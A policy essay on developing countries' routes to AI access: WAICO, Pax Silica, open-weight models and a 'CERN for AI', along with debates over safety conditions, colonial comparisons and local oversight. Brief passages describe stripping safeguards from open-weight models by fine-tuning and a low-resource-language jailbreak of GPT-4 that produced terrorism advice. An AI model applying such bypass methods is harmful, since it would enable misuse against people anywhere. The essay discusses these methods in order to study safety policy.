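The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A Council will make the decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. China has announced no safety or capacity test for members. A Chinese-language report by Xinhua says joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. Someone will have to decide which limits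 are necessary, because WAICO also intends to harmonise technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. If those standards differed from the EU's, they would add to the fragmentation that speakers in Geneva had warned about.

The benefits are vague so far. WAICO plans training, policy exchanges and joint research, and it wants to match countries that need AI with suppliers. If Zambia's agriculture ministry wanted a system to spot crop disease, WAICO might introduce it to a seller, most likely a Chinese company. The ministry and the company would then have to agree on a price, much as they would under the "mutually agreed terms" of the 2024 resolutions.

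### Xi Jinping's offers

China's president, Xi Jinping, made more specific promises when he opened the conference on 17 July. He described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned of a "new historical injustice in AI" and said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

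CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) that China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. That would average about 37 places for each of the Group of 77's 134 members. China also promised cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. BRICS Africa Channel (2026) lists the African Union, the League of Arab States and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, among the regional partners. Nigeria, as an African Union member, could presumably use such a centre without joining WAICO, so joining is not the only way to get Chinese help.

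The conference's chair issued a statement on the same day (People's Daily, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). Chairs usually issue such statements in their own name, so it is weak evidence of what the other governments accept. Secretary-General Guterres, who attended, called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. He added that every nation needs a seat at the table, but did not say that WAICO provides one.

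### Doubts about China's motives

In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked three specialists who benefits from WAICO. One of them, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, argues that Chinese talk of sovereignty in practice means deferring to governments that control information. He thinks institutions gain influence by training officials and setting technical standards as well as by proclaiming principles. If he is right, officials who take the 5,000 training places would learn to govern AI somewhat as China does. But an official from Lesotho who trained in Shanghai could still use the technical skills learned there, such as how to audit hospital software.

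Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, writes that little is known about WAICO's funding and that the organisation seems mostly to bring together programmes China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. She also thinks that sudden changes in American policy, such as the June order, might make China look like the more predictable partner.

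I doubt that a small country should count on China for access to advanced AI, because China uses export controls too. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that go into many electronic products. A month later it suspended the rule for a year. A ministry in Dhaka that moved from American to Chinese suppliers would still depend on what a foreign government chose to allow.

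China also requires chatbots for its public to reflect "core socialist values", and models from Chinese companies often avoid subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Such limits would matter in a system used to teach history, though they may not in one used to read X-rays.

### Models that nobody can switch off

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, all its customers lost the model at once. If a company in Kampala has downloaded one of the open-weight Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese or American government can take that copy away. The Kampala company pays no fee per use. If it rents servers to run the model and their owner drops it, it can move its copy to another host.

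In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) writes that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. Developers have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, against 83,000 of Google's models. These counts are worldwide, and a modified version may be a student's abandoned experiment. They are good evidence of developers' interest but provide little evidence of what African clinics or banks use every day.

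The Ugandan developer Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a multilingual model, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work it used Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train but needed less computing power to run. They could also fit on phones and handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese. One developer's switch cannot prove this for a continent, but Sunbird did change from a Chinese model to an American one without needing either government's permission.

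Running a model still takes equipment. The memory needed to hold it is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A ministry needs no permission to use a model it can download for free, but it does need hardware to run it. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 2 gigabytes and fits on many phones. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 gigabytes at the same precision. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry would need seven just to hold the larger model. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $210,000, and they would draw about 5 kilowatts under full load. The ministry would also need engineers to keep the system working. If it rented computing power instead, it would still depend on whoever owned the hardware.

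The supply of new models is not guaranteed either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told CEIAS that Chinese companies win users by giving away their weights but cannot charge much for the models. She thinks they may lack the money to keep competing. If they ran short of money, or their government told them to stop publishing weights, existing copies would keep working, but their users would slowly fall behind.

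### Releases that nobody can recall

Safety researchers worry about the same permanence that attracts users. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes this point and adds that open-weight models' safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use the models unmonitored. It also recognises the benefits of open-weight models for users with few resources.

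Removing a model's safeguards means training it further on examples in which it complies instead of refusing. A Kenyan publisher could do this to make a Chinese model discuss Tiananmen, and a criminal could do it to make the same model write malicious code. CEIAS quotes Blablová as saying that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing, though China has not announced any plan for this.

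How much it matters that a released model cannot be recalled depends on what the model can do. A system that translates Luganda would not need to be recalled. A model that can find flaws in bank software is more troubling, because a company in Hangzhou can release it without asking the countries whose banks would be attacked. But those banks could also use the model, and run it on their own servers. That would be an advantage over Mythos for an Indian payment company that must keep its data in India.

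Open-weight models also weaken the case for refusing access to closed ones. If a freely available model can do a dangerous task equally well, as Kimi K2.7 did in Anthropic's tests after the June order, keeping a closed model from Nigeria protects nobody from that danger. Restrictions are more useful where the best closed models are still clearly ahead.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. By February 2026 it had 11 signatories, according to CiOL (2026): Australia, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of them (India, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) belong to the Group of 77, but only India is still poor by most measures. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, describes India as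 the first developing country to join Pax Silica.

A country joins the initiative by signing a declaration, but the United States seems to look for partners that can strengthen its supply chains. According to Business Today (2026), others had long seen India mainly as a market and now court it as a contributor. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said it was "really not about China, it is about America". DR Congo might have something to offer such a group because it mines most of the world's cobalt, but Malawi's hospitals would not qualify through good data security alone.

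In return, the United States aims to give trusted partners access to its "full stack", from chips to applications. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the United States had not yet attached a licensing requirement to this offer, and contrasted it with the January 2025 chip rule, which had put India in the middle group. Entrepreneur India's *India Joins US-led ‘Pax Silica’ AI Supply Chain Alliance* (2026) reports that the United States was also trying out a "concierge service" to help signatories buy American AI chips. India's standing had improved greatly in about a year, apparently because Washington wanted it as a partner rather than because Indian data centres had become safer.

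The promise of access has not bound the US government. The order of 12 June ended access for users from every other signatory, including India, which had joined four months earlier. In November the Commerce Department listed Singapore among the countries that need licences for advanced chips. Signatories may get help with purchases but can still lose access without warning.

India's World warns that membership in the group could also bring export controls and conditions on sharing technology that limit India's independence. It also warns that India could end up with the low-value parts of the chip business, such as packaging and assembly. India refines less than 2 per cent of the critical minerals it consumes, so it cannot easily use them to bargain for higher-value work.

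### A "CERN for AI"

Two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum (45 organisations) and the Global South Alliance (26), complained in July 2026 about corporate control of compute. They want to depend on neither the United States nor China. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they write that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The UN panel's figure for the two countries' share of the largest AI supercomputers is close to this, but the panel counted machines by country, not by owner as the networks did.

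One proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose member states pay for machines that few could afford alone. A central hub would coordinate research centres in different places, and innovators and researchers from developing countries could use the centres' computing power. The proposal resembles the regional pools that participants at the Barbados summit wanted.

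If donors paid for 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million, between a tenth and a third of the opening budget of the UN's proposed Global Fund. Shared equally among the 92 vulnerable states, they would give each country continuous use of about 109 chips. One chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could adapt an 8-billion-parameter model to Chichewa, which takes 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, in about 35 hours. At the same speed, the entire pool would need nearly ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that leading companies had passed by 2025. Shared computing on this scale could therefore make countries much better at adapting models without enabling them to compete at the frontier.

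The pool would still need American or Chinese chips. If Brazil hosted a centre, its supplier would probably need a US licence, and the US limit on remote use could become a problem if companies in Cuba or Iran wanted large amounts of computing time. Someone would also have to decide whose projects came first. Donors might insist on security checks, which would reintroduce a safety condition, though perhaps one that developing countries had helped to write.

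CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports that the two networks want "development sovereignty" recognised as a core principle for governing data. They object to a single set of rules for moving data across borders. Under such rules, a foreign company might take Kenyan hospital records abroad, train a model on them and sell it back to Kenya. Development sovereignty would let Kenya keep the records at home or demand a share of the gains. The idea is close to the Group of 77's "policy space", but the networks also want communities to have a say over data alongside governments, and individuals to have strong privacy rights.

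The networks borrow another principle from climate agreements, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones do more. They use it to argue that the world should help pay for AI infrastructure in the South. The principle would also suit safety rules. Malawi, for example, could accept a lighter duty to prevent misuse than the United States would, and expect help in carrying it out.

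The networks also want safeguards, and call for a precautionary approach and a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Several governments that signed the WAICO agreement would probably resist a moratorium on some of these systems.

### The routes compared

| Route | Price | Dependence | Safety duties | Voice in the rules |
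|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | No published fee; members would presumably still pay for commercial systems | China decides how much help to give | A general commitment to safe AI; no announced entry test | A role in a new body that China founded and hosts |
| Open-weight models | Free to download; users pay for chips, power and staff | Existing copies are permanent; new ones depend on the developer | The model's licence and local law, both hard to enforce | None over what developers release |
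| Pax Silica | Market price, with help for buyers | The US government can still restrict supply | US export rules, and any later conditions of the group | A say among partners; the United States leads |
| "CERN for AI" | Public funding; no budget yet | Donors, host countries and chip suppliers | A precautionary approach; access rules not yet written | Led by the South, if donors agree |

Small open-weight models are the cheapest option and leave the user least dependent on a supplier, so few options are better for a government that wants a translation tool or a health chatbot. But they give it no influence over global rules. WAICO offers more influence in principle, but nobody yet knows how its Council will treat a proposal that China dislikes. If India's banks needed the very best model for finding flaws, none of these routes would help much, except perhaps Pax Silica, and India's membership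 in it did not get them Mythos 5 in the summer.

### A divided South?

On the lists from February and July, no country belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. India joined Pax Silica, the American group, but stayed out of WAICO, the Chinese one. An opinion article in The Week (2026) called this a "self-imposed absence" from WAICO. CPPR (2026), the Indian think tank where the article's author works, notes that India was preparing to chair a BRICS summit where AI would be a major subject. The other long-standing BRICS members, Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, had all signed the WAICO agreement.

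Many governments use more than one supplier. Kenya signed up to WAICO, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and can still make ordinary purchases of American chips without a licence. The Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration but, according to the Carnegie Endowment, are working increasingly with China on AI. Brazil's technology ambassador has recommended having more than one supplier for important technologies, and a government that does this arguably has more control over its technological future than one that stays loyal to a bloc.

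No country has clearly lost access to American chips because it joined WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed in July and faced new US licence requirements in November. Singapore and Thailand, which had not signed, faced them too, while Kenya did not.

These choices suggest that developing countries are divided, though mainly over whom to rely on. A government can buy chips from the United States, send officials to train in Shanghai and still support the Group of 77's demands for finance and technology transfer. The Group loses more when a large member gets a private arrangement. If the United States treats India as a trusted partner, India has less reason to fight for rules that help Bangladesh. India's nuclear exemption in 2008 likewise did nothing for Pakistan.

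About 100 members of the Group, including Malawi and Bangladesh, appear on neither list, so neither China's organisation nor the United States' can claim to represent the countries with the least AI.

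## When a condition on access protects others and when it excludes

Most countries will continue to use AI that others make, under conditions that others set, whichever supplier they choose. Some of these conditions protect people in other countries, while others mainly keep the buying country from catching up. Setting out both sides' arguments step by step helps distinguish the two kinds of condition.

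### The two arguments

No delegate has presented the objection as a formal argument. Reconstructed from what developing countries and their supporters say, it runs roughly like this:

1. The states and companies that hold advanced AI decide what counts as being ready for it.
2. They gain from delay, because a country that waits remains a customer or a weaker competitor.
3. They raise the standard as the technology advances.
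4. A judge who gains from delay and can raise the standard will probably keep finding the applicant unready.
5. The condition therefore postpones technological self-determination without end.

The reply can take the same form:

1. Some AI capabilities can gravely harm people who never chose to use them, including people in other countries.
2. Particular safeguards on the recipient's side make that harm much less likely.
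3. A recipient's interest in getting the technology sooner does not outweigh a grave risk to others.
4. Access to those capabilities may therefore wait until the safeguards are in place.

The two conclusions are compatible because the reply justifies making a buyer wait until it has done something specific, while the objection is to a wait that never ends. Each argument can be sound for a different condition, depending on whether its premises are true in that case.

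The claim that the holders decide what counts as ready is only partly true of technical standards. According to the United Nations transcript, an official of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes such standards, told the Geneva Dialogue that developing economies make up more than a third of the countries on its joint AI committee with ISO. But Costa Rica's minister, citing the UN scientific panel, said in Geneva that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

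Not everyone who decides on access gains from delaying it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to approve a bank because it earns nothing from one it turns away, but a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to refuse or at least delay access.

A rising standard can make the wait endless even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose an exporter requires *S* certified security specialists, and a country has *C* of them. If the country's number grows at a yearly rate *g* and the requirement at a rate *r*, the wait is

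years to qualify = ln(*S* ÷ *C*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*)).

A country that has 10 specialists, needs 50 to qualify, and increases its number by 40 per cent a year will qualify in 4.8 years if the requirement stays at 50. If the requirement rises by 20 per cent a year, the country will take 10.4 years. If the requirement also rises by 40 per cent a year, the country will never qualify.

A standard may still have to rise, because attackers improve and a login that was safe in 2024 may be useless now. But a standard tied to the danger should also fall at times, as equally capable models become free to download. The American rule that kept approved foreign data centres about a year behind the newest models was tied instead to how advanced the leader's models were.

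A condition on access makes others wait, so it needs a threshold for how grave the harm must be. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage equal to 5 per cent of a country's GDP. In an economy of $12 billion, that is $600 million, or about 0.002 per cent of the American economy. A threshold fixed in dollars at a level that would worry the United States could therefore miss a disaster in a poor country. Safeguards protect Malawians as well as Americans, which is easy to forget when rich states dominate the discussion of risk.

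The reply also depends on the safeguard working. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly treats computing power as a measure of danger. They report that Ukraine's army uses AI models with only millions of parameters, on devices about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. A limit on large data centres would not affect weapons like these. They conclude that chip controls ration access by capital rather than by demonstrated risk, and that for the Global South this means "enforced technological underdevelopment". They would prefer controls based on tests of what a system can do.

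Their examples are good evidence that limits on computing power miss some weapons, but weaker evidence that the limits achieve nothing, because the models best at finding unknown software flaws have come from companies with a great deal of computing power.

### Six questions

These premises can be checked for any condition by asking six questions:

1. Who would suffer the harm?
2. Does the rule also bind those who made it?
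3. Who judges whether an applicant passes?
4. Is there a published standard, and a way to qualify?
5. Does anyone help applicants to qualify?
6. Would a milder measure do?

The questions about harm and milder measures test the reply, and the other four test the objection by showing whether whoever judges if a condition is met has a reason to be fair, and whether the wait for access can end. The answers below are judgements, and those for schemes that do not exist yet rely on what their proposers promise.

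| Case | Who would suffer? | Binds its makers? | Who judges? | Standard and route? | Help to qualify? | Would a milder measure do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions of 2024 and Geneva Dialogue | No particular group | Binds nobody | Nobody | No entry test | Urged, little funded | No condition to soften |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Mainly the US and allies; anyone, if a thief took a model | No: covered exports, not use at home | US government | For security, yes; for allied status, no | None | Yes: security checks without national limits |
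| Chip rule of November 2026 | Mainly the US and allies | No | US government | Licences, but officials' judgement decides which countries need them | None announced | Probably: equal checks whoever owns the data centre |
| Project Glasswing | Users of common software everywhere | Partly: Anthropic gave up general sales but kept the model | Anthropic | Security rules, but entry by selection | Free use, for members only | Partly: scans without direct access, offered later |
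| Order of 12 June 2026 | Anyone a jailbreak could reach | No: aimed at foreigners | US government | None for users | None | Yes: a better filter for everyone |
| Anthropic's verification levels | Owners and users of hacked systems | No: covers customers | Anthropic, with US officials at the top level | Yes | None announced | Already fairly mild: monitored use |
| Certification of countries | People anywhere | Yes | International body | Yes, though leading states may withhold reasons | Experts and inspectors | Often: monitored remote use |
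| Chips for Peace | People anywhere | Yes | Members and inspectors | Yes, perhaps only for democracies | Money, training, computing | Already narrow: catastrophic risks |
| Belfield's chips agreement | People anywhere | Yes | International agency | Yes, with reassessment | Skills and computing | Already narrow: newest chips in bulk |
| Superintelligence treaty | Everyone | Yes, but existing models stay | Council of the US and China | Clear limits; no way to qualify for banned training | Supervised use of chips | Depends how likely disaster is |
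| WAICO | No particular group | No entry test to apply | China, then a Council | No entry test announced | Training | No condition to soften |
| Pax Silica | The partners' supply chains | No | US government | A declaration, but no published test | Help with buying chips | Yes: open criteria |
| Open-weight models | Anyone, if the model is dangerous | Same model for all | Nobody, after release | No test | None needed | Dangerous models may need a stricter one |
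| "CERN for AI" | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Southern-led body, perhaps with donors | Not yet written | Shared computing | Too early to say |

A condition that does well on some of these questions can still be unjustified. If a product could harm only the people who choose to use it, the supplier should warn them but not make them wait, even if the procedure is fair. If a monitored service would protect outsiders equally well, refusing access altogether is hard to defend, however fair the test. The supplier should have to show that a milder measure would fail, because it knows the model and the applicant usually does not.

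Of the conditions already in force, Anthropic's lowest level of verified access comes closest to what the reply can justify. The hazard falls partly on outsiders, the requirements are published, and a competent small hospital could meet them. The main weakness is that Anthropic sets the requirements, judges who meets them and can change them. The danger behind the order of 12 June was real and gave good reason for some restriction, but the order was a poor choice because it did badly on nearly every question.

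A condition can bind the makers and still lack a fair judge, as the two-member council of the proposed superintelligence treaty shows. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes companies and charities, said in Geneva that a safety standard "set by a few is not accountable, and it is not safe", according to the United Nations transcript. That is a little overstated, because a few good engineers can write a sound rule for guarding a server. Her claim is more convincing for tests of how models behave, because a small group can easily overlook other people's languages and working conditions.

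The proposals for international agreements do better in the table than the real cases, partly because nobody has yet had to pay for the promised help or expel an important ally. Answering the questions also doesn't establish how likely a harm is. Nobody knows exactly how much a given model would help someone make a biological weapon, and waiting for proof could be disastrous. A restriction that lapsed after six months unless independent experts renewed it would allow for caution without excluding a country indefinitely because the risk is uncertain.

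### Testing the colonial comparison

The UN General Assembly's 1960 declaration ruled out unpreparedness as a pretext for delaying independence. Conditions on access to AI can be compared to that pretext because whoever judges a country's readiness may again benefit from delay.

Refusing to sell a country an AI model differs from colonial rule, because colonial governments made laws, collected taxes and used force. If an American company refuses to sell Ghana a model, Ghana's parliament and courts work as they did before. Ypi (2013), in *What's wrong with colonialism*, argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". A company that declines to deal with a country creates no such association.

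An international certification scheme run by a few founding states would more closely resemble colonialism as Ypi describes it, because poorer members would be subject to common rules without having equal terms. On this account, the colonial comparison supports developing countries' demand for a say in the rules better than it supports their demand for the technology.

Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan instead think that colonialism's fundamental wrong is the denial of autonomy, a view that *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* disputes. Their account could be stretched to cover dependence without formal rule. A government loses some of its autonomy if it has to change its foreign policy to keep its hospitals' software running, whereas a ministry that loses one AI model and buys another has lost only an option and some money.

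The hazard also differs in who would suffer from it. Colonial officials claimed that a people could not yet run its own affairs, but that people would have borne most of the harm from any mistakes. A company that withholds a hacking tool can argue that the tool would endanger banks and hospitals in countries that had no part in the sale. A people's right to take risks with its own future does not include a right to impose grave risks on others. But this distinction applies to only some conditions. An exporter that withheld a farming chatbot until Zambia had an AI regulator, for Zambians' own good, would be making almost the same argument as the colonial officials.

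Several scholars doubt that the language of colonialism helps. Ajibona's *Beyond Digital Colonialism* calls the concept "analytically imprecise and normatively counterproductive" for AI governance. It criticizes the idea that Western dominance of technology continues territorial rule, which it separates from the claim that turning life into data follows a colonial logic. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) find three uses of "digital colonialism" and would keep the term for only one. They would call the metaphorical use "data extractivism". The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* objects to "empire" as a name for technology companies and suggests other terms, including "comprador", an old word for a local agent of foreign business. That term is useful here because it draws attention to people inside a poor country who may profit from its dependence.

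Supporters of the comparison can answer that colonial influence never required a colonial governor. Apolitical's *Flagless colonialism* notes that Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, systematically defined "neo-colonialism" in 1965. He used the term for states that look sovereign from outside while others direct their economies and policies. A country that runs its tax office and clinics on one foreign company's model could come to fit that description.

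African writers on AI safety make a similar point. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) write that colonial states and "neo-colonial tech giants", Chinese as well as American, have undermined African sovereignty. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* summarises Abeba Birhane's work as finding colonial motives in algorithmic practices that corporations now drive. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, shows that digital rights activists from the Global South have been actively developing this criticism, so it is not simply something Western academics invented on their behalf.

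The comparison therefore justifies distrusting a judge with a stake in the outcome and watching for dependence, but it does little to justify rejecting every safety condition. It also fits awkwardly with the demand for access. The remedy in 1960 was to hand over power at once, but access to a rented model may leave a country more dependent than before. A minister who took Nkrumah seriously might turn down a cheap foreign service that other members of the Group of 77 would welcome.

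### Oversight as an answer to both sides

Some researchers argue that helping poorer countries check AI would serve both access and safety, because being unable to check it is itself a harm to them. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, made this case in Geneva when she warned of an "oversight gap". At the state level, she said, governments and donors invest too little in evaluation, procurement standards, incident reporting and continuous monitoring. According to the United Nations transcript, she called the ability to evaluate AI at home a way for states to "extend sovereignty". She added that countries with weak independent media and civil society end up borrowing rules from the North.

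In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gives the example that in some local languages the words for "her waters have broken" translate literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system may miss a medical emergency. A local tester who speaks the language could find this problem quickly, and fixing it would make the tool safer and more useful.

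Local testing can also protect people abroad. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) report in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when users asked in Zulu. Someone in Sweden with translation software could have done the same. A South African laboratory that found and reported the weakness would have protected people in both countries, which gives rich countries a self-interested reason to fund one.

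Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* argues that international safety work concentrates on what models can do and overlooks risks that arise when particular institutions use them. Ireri and colleagues agree that Western tests can miss severe harms in Africa, where AI may run on fragile and closely connected infrastructure. But they expect that when models pursue the wrong goals, African conditions will mainly reveal failures that could happen anywhere. If so, developers everywhere could learn from African test results.

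For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. Every strategy heavily emphasised development. They rated attention to safety high in Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies but low in six others, including Egypt's and Senegal's. Concerns about bias, privacy and disinformation were common, but the dangers of very capable models got little attention. These ratings are Iluobe and Selvan's judgements of official documents, which may promise more than a ministry can do.

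Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial" and urge African governments not to treat safety as a concession to outsiders. They are right that harms such as election disinformation are already occurring. But a ministry with ten engineers has to divide their time between testing and building. Testing may pay for itself later by preventing failures, but those savings won't help with this year's budget.

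Institutions from developing countries have asked for this kind of help themselves. The South Centre, a think tank, asked in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for the institutional ability to test, evaluate and verify AI, and for a real part in setting approaches to safety. It also wanted technology transfer to be mandatory, which goes well beyond the "mutually agreed terms" of the 2024 resolutions. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system and test sets for more than 25 African languages.

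Aneja has since questioned the demand for access as well. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the UN's assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and ask who benefits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They want the Dialogue to help regulators and civil society demand disclosure from companies, set procurement standards and report incidents. A health ministry with a good procurement standard could reject a poor product regardless of whether the seller's government considered the ministry ready to use it.

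For the dispute about order, this approach suggests supplying low-risk tools at once while also paying for testing. A supplier could offer more dangerous capabilities through a monitored service while the buyer built its own safeguards. The buyer would then have to wait for only a few products, and would receive help to end that wait.

### The limits of oversight

Wiaterek and colleagues cite recommendations that allow 12 to 24 months, or longer, for building national AI governance. Anthropic expected rivals to match its restricted hacking model within 6 to 12 months, so a country that began when the model appeared might not have finished by the time such tools became common. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore recommend a regional task force under the Africa AI Council, which could share scarce experts and start sooner. Segun and colleagues found concrete work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability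 in only 26.8 per cent of the states they measured, so most would be starting from very little.

Testing in more languages adds to the cost. Digital Watch reports that Africa has more than 2,000 languages and that Masakhane, a network that builds language technology, works on about 50. At an assumed $100,000 per language, thoroughly testing one model would cost $2.5 million in 25 languages and $200 million in 2,000. Developers release new versions several times a year, and each may need its own tests. A regional laboratory would have to leave out most languages, at least at first.

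It is unclear who would pay for testing. It could fit under skills in the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, but the priorities Secretary-General Guterres listed for the fund in February 2026, as reported in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, include no money reserved for testing. Participants at a Geneva meeting the day after the Dialogue called financing the biggest part of the AI divide for developing countries and complained that governments rarely discuss it, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026).

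Training is also wasted if nobody can hire the trainees. A speaker from a Philippine organisation that has trained over 400,000 people told the Geneva session that local governments produce staff who understand AI and then have no budget to employ them. Donors find salaries less attractive to fund than courses, but a testing laboratory has to pay its staff every year.

A state regulator may not want to scrutinize its own government. Segun and colleagues report activists' worries about Uganda's police, who said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. An official body might test the cameras' accuracy without asking whether the police were using them against the opposition. Aneja's inclusion of journalists and civil society therefore matters, though a government that dislikes scrutiny is unlikely to fund them.

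Tests and incident reports can reveal that a model is dangerous, but they do not prevent the theft of its weights, and a thief will not report incidents. For the few models that could do grave harm if stolen, a supplier would still have good reason to require physical and digital security before handing over a copy. Offers of help could also become another barrier if exporters began to require a working national laboratory before selling a translation tool.
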